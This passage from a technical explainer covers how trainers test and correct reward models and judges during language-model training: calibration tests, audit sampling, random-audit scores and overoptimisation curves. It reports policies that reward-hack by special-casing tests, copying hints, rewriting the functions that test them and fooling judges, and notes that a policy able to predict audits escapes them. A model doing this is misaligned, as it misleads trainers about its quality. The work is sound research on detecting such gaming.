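| Internal representations as well | The reward model's own activations | The evaluator computed something useful and did not fully use it |
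| External representations as well | The policy's private reasoning or activations | Information that may be missing from the evaluator's inputs would improve the scores |

Internal representations add no information in principle, because anyone with enough computing power could calculate them from the inputs. They can still help a loss predictor that is too small to calculate them. Some neural networks have an extra output that predicts their own loss. If, after training, this output predicts the loss much better than the self-entropy predictor does, the main output could be improved.

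External representations can contain information that no amount of computation on the inputs would reveal. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses a model trained on X-rays and also has each patient's medical history. Even if the model makes the best possible use of the X-ray, the hospital could use the medical history to predict where the model will go wrong.

A policy that has information its evaluator lacks is in the hospital's position. If the policy copied a story from a source the evaluator has never seen, the policy's record of that source is an external representation. An evaluator could be perfectly multicalibrated on the text of every story and still fail this test. More training on the same inputs would not help, because they don't contain the missing information.

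#### Blind spots

The method misses some errors. If the score is 0.5, the squared error is 0.25 whether the answer is right or wrong, so predicting the loss can't reveal a bias. Suppose all 1,000 programs score 0.5. Of the 200 that special-case the tests, 20 are right, and of the other 800, 480 are right. The scores are 0.4 too high for the first group and 0.1 too low for the second, but no predictor of squared error can do better than always predicting 0.25.

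This happens because 2B − 1 in the identity is zero when B is 0.5. Failures at scores near 0.5 also count for little. Gollakota and colleagues suggest repeating the test with several measures of loss that have different blind spots. Trainers who know the true values could also predict the signed error B − U directly, which has no blind spot.

#### Experiments

Gollakota and colleagues tested the method on two standard datasets, one about whether customers default on credit and the other about whether they respond to a bank's marketing. They trained six types of prediction model and then four types of loss predictor, which received each model's inputs and its prediction. They measured multicalibration error as the worst calibration error among 13 groups of customers in one dataset and 15 in the other.

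Loss predictors had a larger advantage over models with larger multicalibration error. The advantage was also larger within the worst-calibrated groups when the model was poorly calibrated. The advantage was negligible for well-calibrated models, even within individual groups.

These results support using the method to find errors that depend on a model's inputs. The experiments used tables of customer records and no external information, so they give little indication of how well a loss predictor would work on long answers from a language model.

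### How many labels a test needs

Each known true value is a *label*. To detect an average error of size d within a group, trainers need about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) · σ / d)²

labels from that group, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of tests, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an error of size d if there is one. This chance is the test's *power*. When answers are simply right or wrong and all have the same score, σ is at most 0.5.

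With σ = 0.5, detecting an error of 0.05 requires 784 labels from the group. If the group makes up only 2% of answers and trainers choose answers to label at random, they need to label about 39,000 answers to get that many.

| Error to detect | Labels in the group | Random labels if the group is 20% of answers | Random labels if the group is 2% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 49 | 245 | 2,450 |
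| 0.10 | 196 | 980 | 9,800 |
| 0.05 | 784 | 3,920 | 39,200 |
| 0.01 | 19,600 | 98,000 | 980,000 |

Large errors therefore take few labels to find. For an error of 0.6, as in the programs that special-case the tests, the formula gives only about six labels, though it is unreliable for such small samples. Small groups need far fewer labels to test if trainers can recognise their members before labelling. If a simple program can detect special-casing, trainers can label 784 of those answers and skip the 98% of answers that don't special-case the tests.

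The number of labels needed per group grows slowly as trainers test more groups. With 100 groups and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, about five would appear to fail by chance. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, trainers can divide the 5% by the number of groups. Detecting an error of 0.05 then takes about 1,900 labels per group for 100 groups and about 2,900 for 10,000 groups. Each answer's label can be used in every group the answer belongs to.

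Trainers should not simply report the largest error they find, because picking the largest also picks out chance errors, another case of the optimizer's curse. Suppose they divide perfectly calibrated scores into ten bands with 50 labels in each. With σ = 0.5, the largest apparent error will average about 0.13, even though the true error is zero in every band. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* defines a judge's bias in a group as the largest error in any band, so an estimate from a small sample would tend to be too high.

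*Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) avoids much of this problem by dividing each group's result by the standard deviation it would have if the scores were perfectly calibrated. An apparent error of 0.15 in a group with 25 labels is then 1.5 standard deviations, while an error of 0.05 in a group with 2,500 labels is 5. The paper uses the Kuiper metric, which sorts cases by score and finds the range of scores over which the errors add up to the largest total, so the scores don't have to be divided into bands.

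Building an evaluator that passes a whole family of tests usually takes more labels than checking one group. According to earlier work that Lu and colleagues cite, for a permitted error of ε and a large enough number of tests |G|, the labels needed for multicalibration grow roughly as

log|G| / ε² + 1/ε³.

Lu and colleagues proved that requiring only multiaccuracy and ordinary calibration reduces the 1/ε³ term to 1/ε^2.5 if the evaluator may add some randomness to its scores. For ε = 0.05, the term falls from 8,000 to about 1,800. The formulas omit constants and some slowly growing factors, so they are useful for comparing the two properties but not for planning a budget.

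### Errors outside the test class

Passing a test bounds only the kinds of error it was designed to find, and only as precisely as the sample allows. With 784 labels and σ = 0.5, the margin of error is about 0.035. If trainers measure an average error of 0.01 in a group, the true average could still be 0.04. They should report the whole range, since a policy may be able to exploit an error too small to fail the test.

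A test checks only the functions in its test class. In the earlier example of bullet points and confident tone, the scores pass a test of either feature alone but fail a test of the two together. Trainers can add combinations to the class, but 100 yes-or-no features form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. The groups also get smaller as more features are combined. If each feature divides the answers in half independently of the others, only one answer in 1,024 has a particular combination of ten features. Getting 784 labels for that combination would require labeling about 800,000 random answers.

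Trainers can search the class without checking each function separately by training a model to predict the error on half of their labels and testing its predictions on the other half. The class can be infinite. For example, *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) discusses tests that use any linear function of a frozen language model's representation of a text. However, a search that finds no failure does not prove that the class contains none. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that finding a failure is, in general, as hard as a learning problem for which no fast method is known.

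Scores can pass every efficient test and still be far from the true values, as with a logical inductor's prices for the distant digits of π. In a similar case from Dwork and colleagues, half of the outcomes are certain to be 1 and the rest 0, but no efficient program can tell which are which, so a constant prediction of 0.5 passes. If the policy knows which answers are worth 0 because of how it produced them, it can choose those answers whenever they are easier to write.

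## Check the scores against the truth with audits

The tests in the previous section assume that trainers know the true values of some answers. What trainers actually have is a label from an audit, such as an expert's verdict or the result of a more thorough set of tests. If L is the label, they can only measure

B − L = (B − U) − (L − U),

which is the score error minus the label's own error.

Economists have the same difficulty with markets and call it the *joint-hypothesis problem*. To test whether a market prices shares correctly, they compare the shares' returns with the returns a model predicts for their risk. This tests the market and the model at the same time. If small companies' shares do better than the model predicts, the market may have priced them too low, or the model may have underestimated their risk.

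Suppose trainers use audits to measure the average score error on confidently worded answers.

| Evaluator's true error | Label's error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| 0 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |

In the second case, trainers would adjust an evaluator that was already right. The third case is worse, because the scores pass the test while the policy learns to sound confident. More labels from the same source would make the result more precise but still misleading.

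### What the training record cannot reveal

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that looking for warning signs in the training run cannot, in general, replace labels. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic verifier accepts an answer (score 1) or rejects it (score 0).

They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer, so its only possible mistake is to accept a wrong one. Let G be the probability that the policy gives a correct answer, H the probability that it gives a wrong answer that the verifier accepts (an *accepted error*), and N the probability that it gives an answer that the verifier rejects. The average score is G + H, and training pushes this sum up whether the increase comes from G or from H.

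Let q = H/(G + H) be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Then G = (G + H)(1 − q), so correct answers become rarer when q rises enough to outweigh the increase in acceptance.

To find out when q rises, Moya and colleagues study an idealised form of training in which the parameters move continuously in the direction that raises G + H fastest. Write v_G for ∇log G, the rates at which log G changes with each parameter, and define v_H and v_N in the same way. Then q rises exactly when

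(v_H − v_G) · (v_G − v_N) + q‖v_H − v_G‖² > 0.

The dot product in the first term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also tend to favour accepted errors over correct answers. For example, if rejected answers are hesitant, correct ones fairly confident and accepted errors very confident, moving away from hesitant answers helps the accepted errors most. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q because accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to how common they are.

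In the simplest case, the policy has one possible answer of each type and a separate parameter for each. The condition then reduces to H > G. Suppose 30% of answers are correct, 40% are accepted errors and 30% are rejected. Then q rises, but correct answers still become more common because the policy produces fewer rejected answers. If instead 30% are correct, 60% are accepted errors and 10% are rejected, there are few rejected answers left to replace, so correct answers become rarer.

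Early progress is weak evidence that training is going well. Moya and colleagues ran simulations in which the verifier accepted two thirds of the policy's answers at the start. When 10% of the accepted answers were wrong, correctness rose along with the score. When 30% were wrong, correctness rose at first and then fell, and when half were wrong, it fell throughout.

Moya and colleagues prove that even a perfect record of the training run, including every prompt, answer, score, parameter and gradient, has three limits.

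The record cannot show whether any accepted answers are wrong. Neither the verifier nor the training algorithm uses the truth, so the same random choices produce the same run whether every accepted answer is correct or some are wrong. An alarm that uses only the record will therefore go off in both cases or in neither.

Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong does not help identify which ones. The record would be the same if every right accepted answer were wrong and every wrong one were right. Any method that labels an accepted answer from the record would therefore give it the same label in both cases, and that label would be wrong in one of them.

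Because of the same reversal, no update is guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without losing correct answers. An update that makes accepted errors rarer in one world makes correct answers rarer in the other. Adding a KL penalty doesn't provide the guarantee either, because it limits how far the policy moves from the reference model whether the move is good or bad.

These proofs allow for every logically possible assignment, including ones in which a blank page is a correct proof and a careful argument is not. Real trainers can rule out many of these assignments. A monitor that reads the answers and knows some mathematics may catch many errors, but its knowledge of mathematics is information about correctness that did not come from the verifier. The theorems don't rule out useful monitoring, but they show that it requires such information.

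Wang (2026) proves a related result in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* for agents whose trainers can spend resources to reveal hidden events during a task. If two worlds produce the same observations but have opposite outcomes, even unlimited information about those events cannot replace checking some of the outcomes.

### Using audits to correct the updates

Moya and colleagues propose a method in which an audit reveals whether an accepted answer is correct. Trainers use the audits to estimate h = ∇H, the direction in which the frequency of accepted errors rises fastest, and move the parameters in the opposite direction.

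Correct answers depend on the same parameters, so this can make them rarer too. The method therefore first removes the part of h that lies along the ordinary training direction, r = ∇(G + H). Call what is left h⊥. The corrected update is

r − λh⊥,

where λ sets the strength of the correction. To first order, the second term has no effect on G + H, so whatever probability it takes from accepted errors goes to correct answers. If λ‖h⊥‖² is greater than h · r, the verifier's push towards accepted errors, then H falls and G rises.

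The theorem assumes that the audits are correct and cover every accepted error the policy might produce, that the gradients are exact, and that the probabilities change smoothly. If the correction also stays strong enough throughout training, the share of accepted errors obeys

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D/4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt)),

where D is an upper limit on the verifier's pressure towards accepted errors and κ measures how effective the correction is. The initial share fades away, but continuing pressure can keep q above zero.

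Trainers can estimate h without auditing every accepted answer. If they audit accepted answers at random and divide each error's contribution by its probability of being audited, the estimate is right on average, provided every accepted answer has some chance of being audited.

Moya and colleagues tested the method on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. Each prompt gave six digits and a table for replacing each digit with two others, so the correct answer had 12 digits. The verifier checked only the last two digits. The prompt also contained a "hint" in which those two digits were right and the rest were not, so a policy could pass by copying it. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that the verifier would reject.

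| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO without audits | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Correction with h⊥, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Correction with h⊥, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Correction with h, all accepted answers audited | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Correction with h, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. The projection from h to h⊥, which is central to the theorem, did not improve the final result, but it did help early on. After five of the 20 rounds, with every accepted answer audited, correctness was 85.0% with h⊥ and 65.6% with h.

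The experiment shows that a few dozen audits can reverse a common form of hacking. It provides less evidence about rare forms, because 39% of the model's answers were already accepted errors when reinforcement learning began, so almost any batch of audits would have found some.

### Random audits as part of the score

Trainers can also put the result of an audit directly into the score. Let A be 1 if they audit an answer and 0 if they do not, and let p be the probability of an audit. The *random-audit score* is

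B + (A/p)(U − B).

Without an audit, the policy receives the ordinary score B. With one, it receives B plus the full correction divided by p, which makes up for all the times when nobody checked. If a random draw that the policy cannot foresee decides A, its average is p whatever the policy knows, so

E[B + (A/p)(U − B) | I, y] = E[B | I, y] + (p/p) E[U − B | I, y] = E[U | I, y].

The score is therefore unbiased relative to the policy, no matter how poor the evaluator is. Trainers do not need to know what private information the policy has, or to list the groups in which the evaluator might be wrong. The result also holds for answers the policy has never tried.

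The cost is noise. For an answer with score B and true value U, the variance of the random-audit score is

(U − B)²(1 − p)/p.

Suppose the evaluator gives a worthless answer full marks, so B = 1 and U = 0, and trainers audit 1% of answers. The policy receives a reward of 1 when the answer isn't audited and 1 − 100 = −99 when it is. The average reward is 0.99 − 0.99 = 0, which equals U, and the variance is 99.

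The next table shows how many answers like this one trainers must score before the standard error of the average falls to 0.1.

| Share audited | Score if audited | Variance | Answers needed | Audits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −99 | 99 | 9,900 | 99 |
| 5% | −19 | 19 | 1,900 | 95 |
| 25% | −3 | 3 | 300 | 75 |

Auditing less often spreads the audits over many more answers without reducing their total number, and training continues in the meantime. A better evaluator does reduce the noise, because the noise comes only from answers where B differs from U. If the evaluator makes this mistake on 5% of answers and is right about the rest, the average variance at a 1% audit rate falls from 99 to about 5.

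Wang tested a score of this kind by training a language model on arithmetic with a reward model that it could exploit. Training on the reward model alone reduced accuracy from 82% to 32%. Checking 5% of answers and correcting the score raised accuracy to 98%, the same as checking every answer.

The guarantee fails if the policy can predict when an audit will happen. For example, if trainers audit only prompts from a recognisable source, the policy can infer that A is 0 for all other prompts, where its reward is the uncorrected score. Trainers may audit suspicious answers more often, as long as they divide by each answer's actual audit probability and that probability is never zero.

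Random-audit scores are also unsuitable for choosing among finished answers, because they are not calibrated. Suppose half of all answers are correct, the evaluator gives every answer 1, and trainers audit 1%. Among answers whose final score is 1, only 50.3% are correct. Best-of-n selection would rarely pick an answer that an audit had found to be wrong, but the scores would provide almost no information about the others.

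### Improbable oversight

William Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* offered an earlier solution to Christiano's problem that also relies on rare checks and large penalties. The evaluator needs a check with some chance, however small, of catching a forbidden action. When the check catches one, the evaluator gives a penalty inversely proportional to that chance, so any action the agent knows to be forbidden has a negative expected reward. Saunders takes the principle from Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that punishments must be larger when they are less certain.

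In the plagiarism example, the evaluator compares the policy's work with a few books chosen at random from a large library. If the chance of picking the copied book is one in a million and a successful copy earns 1 point, the penalty has to be about a million points.

A random audit must establish an answer's true value, which may be impossible for an original story. Saunders's check only has to reveal evidence against the answer when applied in the right place. This suits cases where a short proof can show that an answer has a flaw but not that it has none.

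The resulting scores are still biased, however. They deter known violations but distort choices when the policy is unsure. Saunders gives the example of a policy choosing whether to analyze Shakespeare or an obscure blog post. Because so many books discuss Shakespeare, an analysis of his work is more likely to resemble one of them by accident. The policy may therefore choose the blog post even if the Shakespeare analysis would be more valuable. The evaluator also has to estimate the probability of detection, which varies with the answer. An estimate that is too low still deters known violations, because it makes the penalty larger.

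Both approaches share a more basic problem, which is that a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has to receive a penalty before the penalty can affect it. At a 1% audit rate, the chance that 100 worthless answers in a row all escape an audit is about 37%, and each answer that escapes makes similar ones more likely. Saunders assumes that the agent can "correctly model the modified reward setup" and so avoid the penalty without experiencing it, but policy-gradient training does not guarantee this.

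Trainers could instead write examples of plagiarism themselves and show the policy the penalties for them. But the policy might learn to avoid only the kinds of plagiarism in the examples, and trainers most need protection from kinds they have not thought of.

### Clipping and normalisation

Many training systems clip extreme rewards to keep the updates stable. If the system limits rewards to between −1 and 1, the −99 in the earlier example becomes −1, and the worthless answer's average reward is

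0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98.

Almost the whole effect of the audit disappears. Even a lower limit of −10 leaves an average of 0.89.

GRPO has a less obvious problem because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* that as the penalty on one answer in a group of eight grows, that answer's advantage approaches −2.5 and every other answer's advantage approaches +0.35. The penalty therefore pushes the policy towards all the other answers, including any accepted errors that the audit missed.

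In one of their examples, a group contains four accepted errors and four ordinary failures. Without audits, the sum of the accepted errors' advantages, divided by the number of answers in the group, is 0.468. Auditing and penalising all of the accepted errors changes this to −0.468. With random audits at a 28% rate, which would give the same average rewards as full auditing, the figure is +0.016, so the policy gets almost no push away from the errors. As audits become rarer, the figure approaches 0.468 again.

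If GRPO subtracts the group average but does not divide by the standard deviation, the expected gradient is again the same as with full auditing. Trainers who want to keep the division can audit whole groups and correct the advantages after dividing. The correction for each answer is the change the audit makes to its advantage, divided by the probability of auditing the group. Optimisers such as Adam and limits on gradient size can still distort the final parameter change.

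Correct expected updates did not guarantee the best results in their experiments on models with 3 and 4 billion parameters that had already begun to hack. On an arithmetic task called Countdown-Code, random audits with the correct weights almost eliminated hacking, but the resulting models scored 6 to 12 percentage points lower on new problems than models trained with a deliberately biased method. That method first audited the groups with the fewest accepted answers, where accepted errors tend to have the largest advantages. It came within about two points of full auditing with 28% as many labels.

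Li and colleagues also found that true scores may not remove hacking quickly. In three runs on LeetCode programming problems, they audited every accepted program and gave each hack the same score as an ordinary failure. After 40 steps, hacks still made up 21%, 8% and 1% of answers. When every accepted program in a group is a hack, all the answers in the group get the same score, so the group produces no update. Scoring hacks below ordinary failures removed the hacks.

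This depends partly on how trainers define true value. If a wrong program is worth 0 whether or not it cheats, an unbiased score won't, on average, reward an honest failure more than a cheating one. Trainers who prefer honest failures should include that preference in U.

### Where the labels come from

If an audit returns a label L that may be wrong, the expected value of the random-audit score is E[L | I, y]. The evaluator's errors still cancel out, but the label's errors carry over in full to the policy's expected score, even if trainers audit only 1% of answers.

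Mistakes that are equally likely on every answer do little harm. If an auditor reverses the correct verdict in 10% of cases at random, right answers still score higher, averaging 0.9 against 0.1 for wrong ones. Errors that depend on something the policy controls are dangerous, and each source of labels has its own errors of this kind.

| Source | Works best for | An error the policy could exploit |
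|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Questions with one final answer | A lucky guess with invented working gets full marks |
| Hidden tests | Programs | A program that also tampers with the visible tests can pass |
| Experts | Open-ended work in their field | Copied ideas can pass unless the expert searches for the source |
| Stronger judge | Large amounts of varied text | Long answers and lists can score too high |

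Li and colleagues' LeetCode experiments show this error in hidden tests. In some runs with random audits, 84% to 95% of answers late in training defined their own version of the function that was supposed to test them, but only 36% to 52% counted as hacks under the hidden tests. Most of the others cheated but also solved the problem correctly, so they passed the hidden tests and training continued to reward the cheating.

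Trainers can miss label errors when they treat agreement as proof of quality. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which the language model GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. This makes GPT-4 a reasonable substitute for a human evaluator, but it does not show that GPT-4 or the human evaluators are right. If both rate long answers higher, that shared preference will raise their agreement.

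Some reference labels come largely from models. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested judges on 54 collections of code. The reference scores came from human experts for 15 of them and from a model calibrated against those experts for the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) finds that most existing evaluation systems either treat a judge's verdicts as the truth or correct them with rules of thumb. Using several judges helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes.

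Trainers should also check the auditors occasionally, ideally with a different kind of evidence. If experts and hidden tests disagree about a program, someone can run it on new inputs to find out which label was wrong. Agreement between two sources is also better evidence when they fail in different ways.

### How much a judge can save

Combining a cheap judge's scores with a few reliable labels gives an estimate of a model's average accuracy. The usual method takes the judge's average score over many answers and adds the average of label minus score on a small random sample. This is the same correction as in the random-audit score, applied to an average rather than to each answer.

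Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many labels such methods can save. With right-or-wrong labels and verdicts, and any number of free verdicts from the judge, the sample of labels becomes at most

1/(1 − ρ²)

times as informative, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. If the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the model answers correctly, and at least half the time, ρ² is at most 0.5. The judge can then at most halve the number of labels needed.

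For example, suppose a model is right 90% of the time. A judge catches all of its wrong answers but also rejects one in nine of the right ones, so it agrees with the truth in 90% of cases. Then ρ² is about 0.44, and 1,000 labels with the judge's help are worth about 1,800 without it.

High agreement alone doesn't guarantee any saving. A judge that ignored the answers and approved 95% of them at random would agree with the truth 86% of the time in this example, but its verdicts would contain no information. Agreement also puts only a loose limit on bias. A judge that agrees with the truth in 90% of cases can still overstate or understate a model's accuracy by up to 10 percentage points.

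Dorner and colleagues tested language models as judges on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one. Letting a judge give probabilities instead helped somewhat, but the saving stayed below a factor of two when the judge rated a stronger model.

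A judge can save much more if it makes fewer mistakes than the model. If it makes a tenth as many, the limit rises from 2 to 20. A judge is most likely to be more accurate than the model when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when developers have plenty of data to train a specialised evaluator.

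## Track the error while the model trains

An audit before training measures the evaluator on the answers the policy gives at that point, but training changes those answers. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking describes how a high score usually goes with real quality at first. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards kinds of answer that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features can dominate the score.

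In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how far an early test can mislead. They trained a model on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini judging each answer against a rubric. On the starting model's answers, about 10% of the judge's verdicts were wrong acceptances, according to a majority of three stronger models. Later they looked only at criteria the judge had newly credited since the previous check, 25 steps earlier. The three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits near the start of training and 65% by the end.

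### Why the average error moves

The average error can change even if the evaluator stays the same, as in the earlier example of guessed answers. Suppose a policy writes both plain and heavily formatted answers.

| Kind of answer | True value | Score | Score error | Share at step 0 | Share at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.55 | 0.50 | −0.05 | 80% | 50% |
| Heavily formatted | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.20 | 20% | 50% |

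At step 0 the average error is zero, so the evaluator passes a test of average error. By step 200 the average score has risen from 0.52 to 0.55 and the average true value has fallen from 0.52 to 0.475, so the average error is 0.075.

The warning sign at step 0 was the spread of the error between groups, which had a standard deviation of 0.10. In a simple model of training, each group's share grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average score. The average error then changes at the rate

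Cov(e, B) = Var(e) + Cov(e, U),

where the variance and covariances are taken over the groups, weighted by their shares. The variance is the spread squared and is never negative, so the error grows unless the overrated answers are enough worse in true value to outweigh it. If formatted answers were worth only 0.2, the same error of +0.20 would give them a score of 0.4, and the policy would move away from them. Trainers therefore need to log each group's average score as well as its error.

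### A procedure

1. Before training, set aside a few hundred prompts on which the policy will never train, and arrange a source of labels that does not depend on the evaluator. If labels are free, as with an answer key, also log them for every training answer, without letting them affect the reward.

2. Every 20 to 25 steps, have the current policy answer these prompts. Score and label the new answers.

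3. Log the average error, and each group's share, average score and average error. If answers are simply right or wrong, log wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, as Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, recommend in a review of 58 studies. Compare recent high-scoring answers with early ones to find groups that nobody listed beforehand.

4. Write down a stopping rule before the run starts. For example, stop if the true value is clearly below its earlier best at two checks in a row while the score has risen, or if a group's error exceeds a set limit while its share is growing.

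5. After stopping, go back to the checkpoint with the best true value and measure it again on fresh prompts to avoid the optimizer's curse.

Requiring two checks in a row to raise an alarm guards against false alarms. With 300 right-or-wrong labels, the margin of error is up to about 0.06. If each of 30 independent checks had a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 53%, but the chance of two in a row would be below 2%.

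Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal for when to stop training that needs no labels. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and trainers compute how much less probable those answers are under the same policy without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the stronger models rated the policy highest. The training score could not show when to stop, because it peaked at or near the last checkpoint every time. There was only one run per setting, and the signal depends on the policy's understanding of the rubric, so it is better as a supplement to labels than as a replacement.

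### A judge that stayed calibrated

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) tracks a judge's calibration through a whole training run. The judge is a language model with about 26 billion parameters that reads a solution and gives a probability that its final answer is correct, without seeing the reference answer. Because judges tend to favour one position, Agnihotri and Kapoor ask the question with the options in both orders and average the results. They then adjust the probability using two parameters, which they fitted on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and froze before training.

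The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model. It trained on 5,584 mathematics problems for 100 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, for a total of 25,600 answers. All the answers were labelled using an answer key, but the labels did not affect the reward.

Three control runs changed only the reward. One used the answer key, one used a coin toss, and the third used an ordinary judge. This judge had the same underlying model, prompt and calibration procedure, but took its probability from the model's next-word predictions.

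| Reward | Accuracy on new problems | Calibration error in training | Average score minus true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | – | – |
| Coin toss | 72.8% | – | – |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% | 0.141 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| New judge | 76.8% | 0.074 | −0.04 to −0.06 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | – | – |

The coin toss is an important control for this family of models because, in an experiment Gupta and Joshi cite, random rewards raised an earlier Qwen model's accuracy on the same benchmark by 21.4 percentage points. Here random rewards added almost nothing, so the new judge's scores probably caused most of the gain. The new judge's 1.3-point lead over the ordinary judge is within the noise.

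The new judge's scores were slightly too low throughout, and the gap showed no trend. The policy's answers grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens on average. They grew almost as much under the answer key, which cannot reward length for its own sake, so the growth doesn't by itself show that the policy was exploiting the judge.

In a separate 50-step run, the policy trained only on the 1,758 problems that it had originally solved at most three times out of eight. The judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right. The reward in this run also included partial credit for sound steps. Right answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, whereas the answer key would have given 1 and 0. The policy still improved, to 74.1%. A policy trained on the same problems with the answer key reached 75.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

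A change in how often the policy is right may explain both results. About 36% of the answers used for calibration were correct. If a score means a 50% chance of being right in that mixture, the same score means a chance of about 27% when only 17% of answers are right, assuming the evidence behind the score is otherwise equally informative. On the full set of problems, where the policy was right much more often, the same effect would make scores too low. The overconfidence on hard problems would then come from the choice of problems rather than from anything the policy learned. Consistent with this, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted stayed at 9–10% throughout the hard run.

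These results come from one run per reward, with one small policy and one subject. Agnihotri and Kapoor's company, FuturixAI, also built the judge. Scores with a low calibration error can still be biased given what the policy knows, because the policy might be able to tell which answers the judge overrated.

### Overoptimisation

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the standard experiments on how true value changes as optimisation continues. They let a large "gold" reward model stand in for true value, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

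d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d. Larger reward models delayed the decline.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same rise and fall under rubric rewards. The team trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, scored the policy's answers to questions from a different benchmark.

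On medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in the stronger judge could not produce this pattern, because it would shift the whole curve by a constant. This rules out a judge that marks every answer down equally, but not one that marks down a style the policy is adopting. The answers themselves are better evidence of a real decline. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to a science question reached the length limit.

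As a remedy, Yang and colleagues remove a random subset of the rubric's criteria at each training step, removing the same criteria for all answers to a prompt. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Criteria removed | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
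| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Removing criteria at random slowed the decline but did not prevent it. This makes sense because the method leaves the expected score nearly unchanged. If all criteria have equal weight, an answer's average score over the random subsets equals its score on the full rubric, so any bias the policy could predict remains. The method does add noise, which is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues suggest that this makes narrow shortcuts harder to learn, but they offer it as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

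Many rubrics state the same requirement several times. If three criteria reward a tidy layout and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria together raises this to 50%. It also improved the stronger judge's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six combinations of subject and model size, though most of these comparisons used one run per condition.

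### When the labels go wrong too

Human labels can become less accurate during training, along with the reward scores. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback made language models more convincing to people but no more accurate. The rate at which people with limited time accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about long passages and by 18% on programming tasks.

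Stronger judges have since shown the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies learned to exploit ordinary judges of every size. When the training judge could reason before scoring, the policy learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge meant to measure true quality. Trainers who logged the difference between two such judges' scores would have seen little error.

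A rubric can hide errors in a similar way. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical run with a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The stronger models rejected only 15–21% of the new credits, with no upward trend. Using the rubric, they picked the trained model's answer over the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they picked the original model's answer on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and little of it penalised mistakes. Some of the labels should therefore come from evaluators who judge the whole answer without the rubric.

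### When error grows and when it stays flat

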